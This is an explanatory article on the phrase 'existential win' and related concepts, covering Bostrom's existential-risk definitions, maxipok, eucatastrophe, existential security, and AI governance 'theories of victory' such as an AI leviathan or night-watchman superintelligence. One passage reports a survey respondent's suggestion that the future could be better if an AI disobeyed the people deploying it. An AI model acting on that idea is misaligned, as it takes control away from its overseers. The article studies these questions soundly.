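# "Existential win": a name for the opposite of existential catastrophe

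## Existential risk and the language of winning, 2002 to 2014

"Existential win" is an informal phrase for humanity securing a very good long-term future. People use it on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and on the Effective Altruism Forum, where members of a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible debate which problems deserve their time and money. The phrase has no standard definition. Its users agree that a win is a future that goes well for humanity as a whole, but disagree about how well it has to go.

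The phrase echoes two older terms that, unlike it, have definitions. An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had, and an existential risk is the chance of such an event. Early work on these terms concentrated on how things can go wrong and treated the opposite, a good outcome, mostly as whatever was left over.

### What an existential catastrophe destroys

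The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they affect (personal, local or global) and by whether the victims can recover (endurable or terminal). His examples of terminal outcomes for a single person are death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime in prison, which leaves the prisoner alive but without much chance of the sort of life he or she hoped for. An existential risk is both global and terminal, so the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom classed a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as endurable, though a horror, because humanity could eventually recover.

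In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he reworded the definition so that an existential risk threatened either the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential to develop in desirable ways. "Premature" explicitly allows for an extinction that comes after humanity has made good use of its time, and "desirable" makes explicit that the definition contains a value judgement. Both ideas were implicit in the 2002 paper.

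The clause about potential is there because humanity can survive and still lose its future. Bostrom named four kinds of failure, borrowing from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper:

- In a bang, intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, such as a nuclear war or the release of an engineered virus.
- In a crunch, people live on but never develop much further. Civilisation might collapse after its members have used up the easily mined coal and oil, or a world government with advanced surveillance might stop technological progress for good.
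- In a shriek, people do become "posthuman", meaning that technology gives them far greater capacities and far longer lives, but the resulting world contains only "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable". This could happen under a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task) with faulty goals. It could also happen under one that faithfully serves the peculiar values of its owners.
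- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then slowly evolves away from the things we value.

Only the bang is extinction by definition.

Much therefore depends on the word "potential", which the 2002 paper does not define, though its cases give a fair idea of the meaning. Potential is measured by what intelligent life could become, so a permanent halt at today's level would be a catastrophe even if nobody felt it as one. Bostrom accepted the odd-sounding consequence that a humanity that never developed advanced technology would, by definition, have suffered an existential disaster. Physics sets the upper limit, since our descendants could reach only a finite part of the universe and its usable energy will eventually run out. He did not count that distant ending as a whimper, because humanity could by then have realised "a good part of its potential". A good part is presumably less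 than all of it, so humanity could escape catastrophe without realising its full potential.

But we cannot use physics to decide which of the reachable futures are worth having. Bostrom conceded that we cannot say which scenarios are shrieks unless we know what is desirable. He gave the example that if the value of a posthuman world depends largely on including as many as possible of the people alive today, then even a smooth transition to such a world eighty years from now would count as an existential disaster, because almost all of those people would have died first (unless someone had greatly extended their lives or frozen their bodies). Without that assumption, the same transition would look like a success. He called this a "profound axiological problem" (one about what has value) and did not try to resolve it. Even calling a bang a disaster requires an assumption about value. Bostrom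 wrote that if it really were better not to exist, we should not count humanity's voluntary extinction as a disaster.

The definitions also don't specify how large a loss must be. "Drastically" could mean losing half the future's value, nine tenths, or more. In an appendix, Bostrom imagined a far future in which "hobbyists", beings who spend part of their resources on things that bring no competitive advantage, live alongside beings who spend everything on competing. If property rights held up across cosmic distances, the hobbyists would keep what they had, but their share of the whole would keep shrinking. Bostrom wrote that this may or may not be a whimper, depending on whether the lost potential is great enough. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, found it still "not completely clear what this notion amounts to". One open choice is whether to measure the loss in potential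 or in expected value, and the expected-value approach dates from 2015.

### Maxipok and the okay outcome

Bostrom used this account of what can go wrong to derive a rule of thumb for moral action, which he called maxipok: maximise the probability of an okay outcome. He defined an okay outcome (later usually written "OK outcome") as "any outcome that avoids existential disaster", and did not describe the good side further. He likewise estimated humanity's prospects by listing the ways to fail, giving each a probability, and subtracting the total from one to get the "success-probability". He thought it misguided to set the overall chance of disaster below 25%, which leaves at most 75% for success, and "success" here includes every future that is not a disaster.

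An okay outcome has to be quite good, despite the name. Bare survival is not enough, since a humanity stuck forever at a low level of development has suffered a crunch. A technologically advanced civilisation run for the benefit of one tyrant does not qualify either. But maxipok gives no reason to prefer one okay outcome to another. A civilisation that spreads through the galaxy and keeps just enough of what matters to avoid drastic losses is okay, and so is one that comes close to the best future physically possible. Someone who followed the rule strictly would not accept even the smallest increase in the chance of catastrophe to get the second instead of the first.

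How much this matters depends on expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. Let the best possible future be worth 100 and extinction worth 0, and suppose that humanity has to choose between two policies:

| | Chance of survival | Value of the future if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious policy | 90% | 70 | 0.9 × 70 = 63 |
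| Ambitious policy | 80% | 90 | 0.8 × 90 = 72 |

If a future worth 70 counts as okay, maxipok favours the cautious policy, because its chance of an okay outcome is 90% rather than 80%. Expected value favours the ambitious policy, because the better future more than makes up for the added danger. If a future worth 70 does not count as okay, because a loss of 30 is already drastic, the cautious policy has no chance of an okay outcome and maxipok also favours the ambitious one. The numbers are invented, but they show that maxipok's recommendation can depend on exactly where the line for "drastic" falls, which neither of the two definitions specifies.

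None of this would matter if all okay futures were worth about the same amount, *V*, and all catastrophes were worth about nothing. Expected value would then be roughly *p* × *V*, where *p* is the probability of an okay outcome, and the only way to raise it would be to raise *p*. Following maxipok and maximizing expected value would therefore always lead to the same choices. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against maxipok by questioning whether likely futures divide so neatly.

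Bostrom described maxipok as a prima facie suggestion and "a kind of satisficing rule", meaning one that settles for what is good enough, rather than a full theory of what to aim for. He contrasted it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Since nobody can rule out sudden extinction (a physical upheaval that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago might arrive at any moment), the worst case of every action is that everyone dies soon. Under maximin, people should therefore choose whatever is most enjoyable on that assumption, whereas under maxipok they should work on surviving.

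Bostrom's coarse division of outcomes into disaster and everything else also had a practical purpose. He argued that moral effort tends to go to projects that feel good, and that existential risks offer little of that feeling because they do not yet hurt anybody. In 2002, by his reckoning, there was more scholarly work on the habits of the dung fly than on existential risk. The division was probably enough for a reader deciding whether to take the subject seriously at all. It is much less useful to anyone who has to say what the future should contain, including the would-be designers of a superintelligence, who would have to give the machine a goal.

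### Winning in the Friendly AI literature

"Friendly AI" meant both a superintelligence that would be good for humanity and the theory of how to build one. Bostrom's 2002 paper refers readers to the Friendly AI literature for more on how a badly programmed superintelligence might destroy us. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the leading theorist of Friendly AI, divided the work into three problems in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The designers must ensure that the AI's goals stay fixed while it rewrites itself, choose something nice for it to do, and find a way of specifying goals that does not end up killing everyone. He considered the third problem the hard part. For instance, an AI that learned to make humans smile might satisfy its goal by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

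The language of winning appears in this setting. Yudkowsky wrote that the goal was "not to put up a good fight, but to win", and added that winning is a good deal harder. He was warning readers not to be distracted by arguments about what a Friendly AI should do with its power. Such arguments are easy and fun, and he compared them to planning the victory party before the revolution, at a time when humanity had no prospect of putting up any fight at all. Without a solution to the technical problems, the designers' intentions would make no difference to the outcome.

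Yet he did not think the goal could be left unspecified. A project might find the money and the people, solve the technical problems, finish before any careless rival, and still fail because it had nothing worthwhile for the AI to do. He again compared this to revolutions, claiming that most of those that take power fail at the last part of the problem, "being nice", and go on to wreak havoc. He concluded, "To win you need to win on every critical stage of the problem", so winning in this sense includes both survival and what comes after it.

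This account and maxipok agree about many failures. For example, an AI that took over the world and used it badly would also be a shriek in Bostrom's scheme. The two accounts differ over what is needed besides avoiding failure. A person can follow maxipok without any picture of a good future, but a designer who builds a machine to avoid disaster must also decide, or arrange for something else to decide, what it will do instead.

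Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" proposes that an AI work out the volition of humankind. He explains volition with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so although Fred chooses A, in another sense he wants B, and Yudkowsky calls this second sense Fred's volition. Humankind's volition is what we would want if we knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were", so far as those wishes agreed with one another. The proposal describes a procedure for finding out what a good future is, without specifying that future.

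Yudkowsky wanted the AI to require less agreement among people to rule out a narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into one. He thought the starting design should be "conservative about saying 'yes'", and that if human wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely. He reasoned that guesses about what our wiser selves would want become less reliable the further they reach, and that a mistaken "do this" is more dangerous than a mistaken "don't". The same asymmetry may help explain why existential catastrophe was defined long before anyone tried to define its opposite, since people with very different ideals can agree on outcomes they want to avoid, such as a solar system full of smiley faces.

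The passage about winning shows that by 2004 a writer on superintelligence was already using "win" for an outcome that had to be good as well as survivable. The passage does not contain the phrase "existential win", however, and "win" is too common a word for its later reappearance to be evidence that the later usage came from this one.

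## Existential eucatastrophe and existential security, from 2015

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) defined the opposite of an existential catastrophe while trying to improve the definition of existential catastrophe. Their four-page report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, examined two existing definitions and found a case that each handled badly. It then proposed a replacement, which could also be reversed to define the opposite.

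### From extinction to expected value

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is any event that ends the existence of our descendants. Cotton-Barratt and Ord tested it on an imaginary totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming stops for decades and everybody dies. By this definition, the eruption is the catastrophe. But most of the damage happens when the regime takes over, because from then on something is bound to wipe out humanity eventually.

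Bostrom's definition, which includes the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, correctly places the catastrophe at the takeover. The definition works less well if we change the story to give humanity a slight chance of escape. If the takeover is not an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out something we should avoid for the same reasons. If it is one and humanity escapes, the loss wasn't permanent, as the definition requires. Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that potential comes in degrees, and they redefined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value".

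Suppose, for illustration, that a good future is worth 100, every other outcome is worth 0, and humanity has a 50% chance of the good future. The expected value is 50. If a regime then takes over, leaving a 2% chance of escaping back to humanity's earlier position, the expected value drops to 0.02 × 50 = 1. The takeover destroys 98% of the expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe whatever happens later. If the regime then closes the last way out, the expected value falls from 1 to 0. This is another existential catastrophe, a consequence that Cotton-Barratt and Ord accepted. The takeover removes 49 units of expected value and closing the exit removes only 1, so anyone deciding which to prevent would have to consider the amounts lost as well as the fractions.

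The definition depends on whose probabilities we use. In the LessWrong thread announcing *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, readers imagined people discovering that a comet was on course to hit the Earth. The discovery would make their estimate of the future's value collapse, so it would seem to be the catastrophe, and people could avoid catastrophes by not looking. Cotton-Barratt answered that the report specified objective probabilities to avoid this problem. When a reader asked where such probabilities come from, he suggested imagining the estimates of an outside observer who is well informed but not perfectly informed.

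Greaves later gave another answer. In her example, a dictatorship secretly makes itself permanent, and its subjects eventually find out. She wanted to count the takeover as the catastrophe and the discovery only as evidence of it. Her preferred definition therefore depends on what an event would cause, rather than what it would reveal, given the evidence available to whoever is making the judgement. The discovery does not make the dictatorship permanent, so it no longer counts as a catastrophe.

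Readers also complained that the definition depends entirely on what "value" means. One pointed out that for Christians, irrefutable proof that the story of Jesus was a hoax would be an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt replied that value was meant to be subjective, and that what counts as a catastrophe ought to depend on one's moral views. This is reasonable, but it means that two people can agree on every fact and probability and still disagree about whether an event was a catastrophe or its opposite.

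Anders Sandberg noted in *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)* that if the future's value has no upper limit, its expected value can be infinite or undefined, which leaves no "large fraction" to lose. He suggested comparing the whole range of outcomes before and after an event. If the event lowers the chance of reaching some levels of value and raises it for none, it has made things worse, even if no average can be calculated.

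### The good turn

If humanity escapes the regime, as it has a 2% chance of doing, the expected value rises from 1 back to 50. Cotton-Barratt and Ord called such an event an existential eucatastrophe, meaning one "which causes there to be much more expected value after the event than before". Humanity's prospects may still be poor after an existential eucatastrophe. In the example, the escapees still have a 50% chance of losing everything, just as their ancestors did before the takeover.

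J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" in his essay *On Fairy-Stories*, joining the Greek *eu-*, "good", to "catastrophe" in its old sense of a sudden turn. He regarded tragedy as the true form of drama and its opposite as the true form of fairy tale, and complained that "we do not appear to possess a word that expresses this opposite" (quoted on Tolkien Gateway, a reference site on his work). The word fits Cotton-Barratt and Ord's use a little awkwardly, because they wanted people to work towards an existential eucatastrophe, while the turn in Tolkien's stories usually comes by grace rather than heroic effort.

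"Existential Risk and Existential Hope: Definitions" gives the origin of life as a historical example of an existential eucatastrophe, because the expected value of the planet's future may have become much bigger when life first appeared. Multicellular life and intelligence may be further examples, to the extent that they were not bound to arise anyway. More generally, the paper counts getting past any "great filter", a step towards an advanced civilisation so unlikely that it happens on few planets. Before such a step, the expected value is low because the chance of success is small.

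Cotton-Barratt and Ord admitted that the new term is partly redundant under Bostrom's definition. Bostrom compares the actual future with the best that humanity could reach, so failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe. But they argued that people think more naturally about events than non-events. If life never arises on a planet where it might have, we could call this a catastrophe lasting billions of years in which nothing happened, but it is clearer to say that a eucatastrophe failed to occur.

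Finally, they called the chance of a eucatastrophe "existential hope", to match "risk" as the chance of a catastrophe. They thought some people were already trying to increase existential hope by preparing the world for whatever obstacles might come, while others worked on averting specific threats.

### Whether the idea is useful

Greaves was not persuaded by this division of labour. If the obstacles ahead are mostly dangers, preparing for them is a general way of reducing existential risk, and she found its supposed connection with eucatastrophes "obscure". She accepted that the term is useful for describing an escape from a dictatorship, because we can then say both that preventing the takeover was worth almost any sacrifice and that things turned out much better than anyone had reason to expect. She added the industrial revolution to the possible past examples, and listed space settlement,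 human enhancement and friendly advanced AI as possible future ones.

She also showed that reducing risk and increasing hope are often the same activity. Suppose some development, S, would make the future far better. The table gives invented values of 100 for a future with S, 20 for a future without it, and 0 for immediate extinction.

| Chance of S beforehand | Expected value beforehand | Change if S happens | Change if S becomes impossible |
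|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | +40 | −40 |
| 98% | 98.4 | +1.6 | −78.4 |
| 2% | 21.6 | +78.4 | −1.6 |

If the chance of S is 50%, getting S is a eucatastrophe and losing it is a catastrophe, so anyone who makes S more likely both raises existential hope and lowers existential risk. At 98%, S is close to the status quo, so its arrival adds little and only its loss would be an existential event. At 2%, only its arrival would be. The separate vocabulary of hope is therefore most useful for outcomes that are currently unlikely but that someone can influence.

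Greaves's other exception comes from the ordinary meaning of "event". Founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is an event, but never founding one is not, so one might call the founding a eucatastrophe without calling the failure to found one a catastrophe. She left "somewhat open" whether there are plausible eucatastrophes that people can effectively bring about.

In *Increasing existential hope as an effective cause?*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) asked members of the Effective Altruism Forum what existential hopes they could aim for. One suggested whole brain emulation (running a person's mind on a computer) and the full automation of the work needed to keep everyone comfortable. Another reply pointed out that we would expect to develop these eventually, so getting them earlier might be very good for people in the medium term while barely changing the expected value of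 the long-term future.

### The dispute over the name

In the same discussion, Cotton-Barratt explained that English has no word for the chance of a good thing. Earlier drafts of the report used only "existential eucatastrophe", which had the right meaning, until someone objected that most people would not know the word, would see "catastrophe" in it and assume it meant something bad. He and Ord added "existential hope" to give roughly the right impression. A commenter noted that this term also had a drawback, because it sounds like the opposite of existential despair.

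Other participants suggested "existential dream", or "x-dream", and people liked its connotations. But a dream does not sound like something one can increase or decrease, so the term does not pair well with "risk". Someone else proposed "existential reward", but the reply was that it had neither the right connotations nor the right meaning. "Existential opportunity", "profit" and "gain" also came up, though the person who suggested "profit" and "gain" thought they sounded mercantile.

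In early 2022 the Foresight Institute, in *Re-launching Existentialhope.com*, offered a prize of 0.15 ether, a cryptocurrency, then worth around $500, for a better term than "eucatastrophe". The institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, had found that many people hear the word as an odd pronunciation of "catastrophe". Entries could draw on any language but had to make people think of a big positive surprise. Suggestions on the Effective Altruism Forum included "existential windfall", "existential bonanza" and "anastrophe", which already has another meaning in rhetoric. A one-word reply there names "efflorescence" as the winner, but this is weak evidence.

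"Existential hope" lasted better, though its meaning loosened. *Existential Hope Day 2023* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2023) described a Foresight workshop, with Ord among the speakers, that set out to clarify the term and ask why people might have sidelined such concepts. Participants wrote scenarios of futures they would like, including a society spread across habitats in space and a countryside with pathways for flying electric bicycles. They did not have to estimate how much these futures would add to expected value.

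### Existential security

Cotton-Barratt's first example of an existential hope was government that takes a longer view, which might benefit humanity by lowering the risk it faces afterwards. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Ord made lasting safety of this kind humanity's immediate goal. He called it existential security, a state in which existential risk "is low and stays low". *What is existential security?* (Aird, 2020), which summarises Ord's account, traced the term to a 2018 interview with the philosopher William MacAskill.

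The word "stays" does most of the work. Ord calculated that if humanity cut existential risk to 1% per century and held it there, it would last another 100 centuries on average, which is only 5% as long as it has survived already. The chance of getting through 1,000 centuries would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 1 in 23,000. If instead each century's risk were a tenth lower than the last (1%, then 0.9%, then 0.81%), the chance of surviving every century would be

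0.99 × 0.991 × 0.9919 × … ≈ 90.5%.

The risks shrink fast enough that their total stays near 10%, however long the series continues. Aird pointed out that a constant risk could also be consistent with security if it were tiny. A risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year, for example, adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

Ord thought that a steady decline in risk might be easier than it sounds, because institutions for managing risk, and a better understanding of it, last into later centuries, and humanity may eventually run out of dangerous new technologies to invent. He distinguished between preserving humanity's potential, by dealing with the dangers of the next few decades, and protecting it, by setting up safeguards against later dangers. He compared the first to fighting the latest fire and the second to making sure that fire will never again be a serious threat.

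Existential security is the first phase of a three-part strategy. The second is the long reflection, in which a safe humanity works out what to do with its future before committing itself. The third is achieving humanity's potential. This order allows people to agree on security without first agreeing on what the best future would be. It also means that humanity may be secure before it has achieved anything very good.

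Reaching security may or may not be a eucatastrophe. In the earlier example, where humanity has a 50% chance of a future worth 100, security that raised the chance to 95% would nearly double the expected value, from 50 to 95. If the chance were already 90%, raising it to 95% would add only 5.

### Theories of victory

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies risks from AI, argued in 2024 that existential security should be the central goal of AI governance. People in the field had mostly described their task as a list of outcomes to prevent, such as losing control of an AI or letting someone misuse one. The group thought that aiming for a single state would make it easier to plan and to notice when one organisation's strategy undermines another's. It compared this to chess, where beginners often do better by learning one sound arrangement of their pieces than by memorising every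 trap.

The group borrowed the term "theory of victory" from military strategy. Such a theory consists of an "endgame", in which the existential risk from AI is negligible, and a plausible strategy for getting there. The endgame must also leave humanity's options open, so that something like a long reflection can follow. Convergence Analysis stated that an endgame only keeps human flourishing possible and does not describe it.

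The group's numerical standard, an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years, is looser than Ord's. If the risk is constant, an expected time of 1,000 years implies a risk of almost 10% per century, about ten times the level that Ord considered only a start. This might be enough for a pause to think, but it could not protect a very long future unless the risk later fell.

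Convergence Analysis examined three theories without choosing between them:

- Under a moratorium, governments would agree to stop AI development beyond a certain threshold, indefinitely. This would remove the danger at its source and humanity could lift the ban later, but it would take unprecedented international coordination and tight control over computing power.
- An "AI leviathan" would be a single well-controlled AI, or an agency equipped with one, with the power to enforce security. It could solve the problem of enforcement, but any mistake in its design might become permanent.
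- Defensive acceleration means using AI to develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. It rules out no technology for good, but private companies have little incentive to follow such a plan, and it is often hard to know in advance whether a technology will favour attack or defence.

Bertrand Russell proposed something like the leviathan shortly after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He suggested that the United States use its temporary monopoly on atomic weapons to impose disarmament on most of the world, by war if necessary, and so create an international authority that nobody could resist.

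*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) is a more restrained version of the same idea ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence). The proposal is for a situation in which developers have learned to build AIs they can trust and the great powers are racing each other. It is named after the night-watchman state, a minimal government that protects people from violence and theft and does little else, and the AI would do the same for countries. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would warn Russia that the invasion could not succeed, and if Russia went ahead, it would destroy the weapons without hurting anybody. It would also stop large-scale bioterrorism, prevent anyone from building a rival superintelligence that might overpower it, and block early claims to other parts of the galaxy. The major powers would agree on its duties beforehand, verify that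 the builders had kept to them, and be able to amend them or retire the AI by consensus.

The plan is attractive because it is supposed to settle very little. It would leave questions about world government and the use of space for people with better advice to decide later. Several commenters doubted that such a powerful system could have such a modest role. One argued that a global entity with a monopoly on violence is alarmingly close to global authoritarianism, which is itself an existential risk.

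Another commenter found a problem that remains even if the AI behaves perfectly. Countries bargain today knowing they can go to war as a last resort. Once the night watchman rules out war, what they negotiate will depend on what happens if they fail to agree. On Earth, the default could be that everyone keeps what they have. But nobody owns the rest of the galaxy yet, so the designers would have to choose a rule for it, and any government that expected to lose under that rule might oppose the whole project. The major powers could therefore end up bargaining over space before they switched the night watchman on, even though the plan was meant to leave that question to a wiser humanity.

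## Who has written "existential win", and what they meant

A search of LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and several sites that copy their posts found only two texts containing the phrase "existential win", both from 2021. In the first, one commenter used the phrase in passing and another asked what it meant. In the second, a writer used it in an argument about what people would do with a superintelligence. Neither text pairs the phrase with "existential loss".

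These are the earliest uses found, but there may well be earlier ones. A search can't cover conversations, private documents or deleted comments, and it can easily miss two words in a long thread. Both writers used the phrase without first explaining it. It might already have been in use, or they could have arrived at it independently, since anyone who knows "existential risk" can form "existential win" and expect to be understood.

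### The exchange about 90%

The first text is a discussion of a survey by Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that studies how to make advanced AI safe. Bensinger (2021), in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, put two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 answered. He asked how likely the future was to be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, first because humanity had done too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them wanted. The median answers were 20% and 30%.

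"Drastically" comes from Bostrom's definition of existential risk. One respondent complained that the wording could describe either a great future that might have been drastically better or the destruction of the world. This person tried to give a probability between those for the two readings, and would have given a lower one if only the destruction of the world counted.

The exchange about winning took place no earlier than 1 June, when the survey results were published, according to a later note in Bensinger's *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*. It probably took place within the next two weeks, because someone else in the thread promised the results of a second survey "this week", and people were discussing that survey by 14 June.

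The exchange began with a commenter, apparently Linch Zhang (one comment contains a note initialed LZ), who was unsure whether "drastically less" referred to a share of the future's value or to an absolute amount. A future 99.9% as good as it could have been is still very good, but if the possible value is astronomically large, so is the missing 0.1%. Bensinger answered that he meant a share. As he understood it, every day humanity delays settling the universe puts hundreds of thousands of stars permanently out of reach, so almost any mistake would be enormous in absolute terms. He considered the concept of existential risk useful because it picks out threats to a large fraction of the total.

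Zhang asked how large the fraction had to be. Elsewhere in the discussion, Bensinger had written that losing one galaxy would not be an existential catastrophe, but losing 10% of all reachable galaxies clearly would be. Zhang found this debatable and could imagine some longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future) thinking that "getting 90% of the possible value is basically an existential win".

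Bensinger asked for a definition. He agreed that such a future would be a win, since humanity would have beaten some of the risks that now seem large, but he also thought it would be an existential catastrophe. He wouldn't call that future a win if "win" meant "zero x-catastrophes".

The same future can be called both a win and a catastrophe because the two words imply different comparisons. A future with 90% of the possible value is superb compared with extinction, which is what most people in the thread were worried about, but it is still a tenth short of the best that humanity could have done. Bostrom's definition uses the second comparison, while "win" in ordinary use suggests something closer to the first.

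### Where the loss becomes a catastrophe

They then argued about smaller losses. Zhang suggested that Bensinger was implicitly treating a loss of 0.1% as acceptable. Bensinger objected strongly to "acceptable", saying that such a loss would be very bad and that people should avoid it if they could, although it would not quite be an existential catastrophe. Zhang conceded that the word was sloppy, but doubted that Bostrom's phrase "drastically curtail" was precise enough to separate 0.1% from 10%.

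To see what Bostrom might have had in mind, Zhang tried a calculation. Bostrom had written that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by more than 10 million years. He had also treated the delays that people could realistically affect, of years or decades, as a separate and lesser concern. If a delay of 10 million years costs about 1% of the future's value, a delay of 100 years costs

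(100 ÷ 10,000,000) × 1% = 0.00001%,

or one part in 10 million. Bostrom presumably did not regard a loss of that size as an existential catastrophe. But this is 10,000 times smaller than the 0.1% that Zhang had asked about, so it hardly narrows things down.

Another commenter thought Bensinger's line was much too low, because most people would take "drastically" to mean losing the vast majority of our potential, perhaps 90% or more. The commenter quoted Ord, who had left the threshold vague but reserved "existential catastrophe" for cases in which humanity loses most of its potential and "very little remains". Bensinger accepted that his definition was nonstandard. After rereading Bostrom's later work, he thought Bostrom probably agreed with Ord, because one of Bostrom's categories of existential risk covers futures that achieve only a small fraction of what was possible. Bensinger still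 found it odd to say that losing 40% of the future was not an existential catastrophe, and he had more often wanted to distinguish a 40% loss from a 0.4% loss than from a 90% loss.

The table shows what follows from four possible thresholds. Bensinger favoured 10%, Zhang thought some respondents might have meant 30% or 50%, and the other commenter suggested about 90%.

| Share of the future's value lost | Catastrophe if the threshold is 10%? | 30%? | 50%? | 90%? |
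|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | No | No | No | No |
| 10% | Yes | No | No | No |
| 40% | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 70% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 95% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a win is any future without a catastrophe, the probability of a win also depends on the threshold. Suppose a forecaster expects a 20% chance of losing everything, a 30% chance of losing a fifth of the future's value, and a 50% chance of losing nothing. The chance of a win is then 50% if the threshold is 10% and 80% if it is 30%, even though the forecast is the same.

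Zhang suggested that Bensinger could have put a number in the question, which Bensinger agreed would probably have been better, or asked what fraction of the future's value people expected to lose. The forecaster in the example would answer 0.2 × 100% + 0.3 × 20% = 26%, without deciding what counts as a catastrophe. But a small chance of losing everything and the certainty of losing a little can give the same average, and people often want to know which they face.

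Bensinger had left the wording vague on purpose. If a failure with advanced AI almost always destroys 98% or more of the future's value, it makes no difference whether the threshold is 50% or 80%, and he didn't want respondents to get stuck on it. This is a good reason if the premise is true, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who expects many futures to fall in the middle.

It is hard to tell how much the wording affected the answers. The second survey used Bostrom's 2013 definition of an existential catastrophe, adding that this included cases in which humanity survives but uses AI badly enough to fall permanently and drastically short of its potential. Its median estimate was 10%, compared with 30% for Bensinger's second question, even though Bensinger's question covered fewer causes of disaster. One of the people who ran the second survey suggested that "drastically less" value might sound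 likelier than "existential catastrophe". But Bensinger's survey also had a larger share of MIRI staff, who were much more pessimistic than the other respondents. They made up about 19% of the people who gave an affiliation, compared with about 2% in the second survey. The second survey also offered a list of probabilities to choose from, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have encouraged low answers.

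### Earthly Utopia

The second known use of "existential win" is in *The Governance Problem and the "Pretty Good" X-Risk* (Stein-Perlman, 2021), a post published on 28 August 2021. It argued that a great future requires both a superintelligence that does what its operators want and operators who want something great. One respondent to Bensinger's survey raised the same problem, noting that the people deploying an AI might want things that are bad for the future as a whole, in which case the future could be better if the AI disobeyed them.

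He illustrated this with a bargain called Earthly Utopia. Human civilisation would last on Earth for 10 billion years, and almost everyone would have a better life than anyone has had so far, with freedom, beauty, deep relationships and meaningful work. In return, humanity would have to agree never to use resources from outside the solar system.

Stein-Perlman thought that today's elites, or almost any other group of people, would overwhelmingly choose this bargain over the status quo, but that wiser versions of the same people would probably consider it the greatest catastrophe ever. The reasoning depends on the premise that an astronomical number of wonderful planets is astronomically better than one. If so, accepting the bargain throws away nearly everything. Bensinger estimates that a single day's delay loses hundreds of thousands of stars, and Earthly Utopia gives up every star but one.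 Readers who reject the premise, perhaps because they think a second wonderful planet adds little to the first, have no reason to see a catastrophe here.

Stein-Perlman used the phrase "existential win" in a passage adapted from Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem*. The dialogue compares building a superintelligence to launching a rocket at the Moon before anybody knows how to aim one, in which case it hardly matters who launches it. In Stein-Perlman's version, the difficulty is choosing the target rather than aiming. Even if the operators could make the AI do exactly what they wanted, he wrote, the choice between Google, the United States and North Korea "won't make a major difference to the probability of an existential win", because none of them currently wants what is optimal.

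The bar for a win is therefore very high. He expected that if humanity survived and built a powerful AI that obeyed its operators, the future would almost certainly be wonderful by ordinary standards, yet he regarded most such futures as existential catastrophes. He used "great" to mean near-optimal, or roughly what we would achieve if we were thoughtful, wise, coordinated and successful. He gave no percentage, so it is unclear whether he would have counted the 90% future as a win, but Earthly Utopia clearly would not qualify.

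Winning doesn't require anyone to know the best future in advance. In Stein-Perlman's level 0 decision, the operators give the superintelligence a near-perfect goal. At level 1, they hand the choice to a system that will almost certainly pick such a goal without wasting much time or many resources. At level 2, they hand it to a system that will set up a level 1 system, and so on. A well-designed long reflection could be a suitable system. So could an AI built with "indirect normativity", which means telling it how to work out its goal instead of giving it one, as in Yudkowsky's proposal about humankind's volition.

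The danger is that people will make the final choice too early or give it to the wrong body. For example, a government might hand the decision to a panel of poorly chosen experts, or to all its voters, before anyone asks the superintelligence for advice. It might bind itself to a badly written constitution for the AI, or its officials might fail to agree and leave a mediocre default in place. Stein-Perlman was generally more pessimistic about worlds where several powers have superintelligences, because each can make the same mistakes and they can also fight one another. He thought the prevailing ideas and institutions just before superintelligence arrives would mostly determine the outcome. It would therefore help if respectable opinion by then regarded something like a long reflection as the only legitimate first use of the technology.

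### Three factors

In a footnote, Stein-Perlman divided the chance of a win into three parts:

P(win) = P(survive until powerful AI) × P(powerful AI is aligned) × P(great use).

"Aligned" here means that the AI does what its operator wants. He called the corresponding tasks the survival problem, the alignment problem and the governance problem. To be multiplied together, each probability must be conditional on the earlier steps having gone well, so the last factor is the chance of a great use given that humanity has survived and built an aligned AI.

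Suppose that the three probabilities are 90%, 50% and 20%. (He did not estimate them.) There are then four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity does not survive until powerful AI | 1 − 0.9 | 10% |
| Humanity survives, but the AI is not aligned | 0.9 × 0.5 | 45% |
| The AI is aligned, but its use is not great | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 36% |
| Existential win | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 9% |

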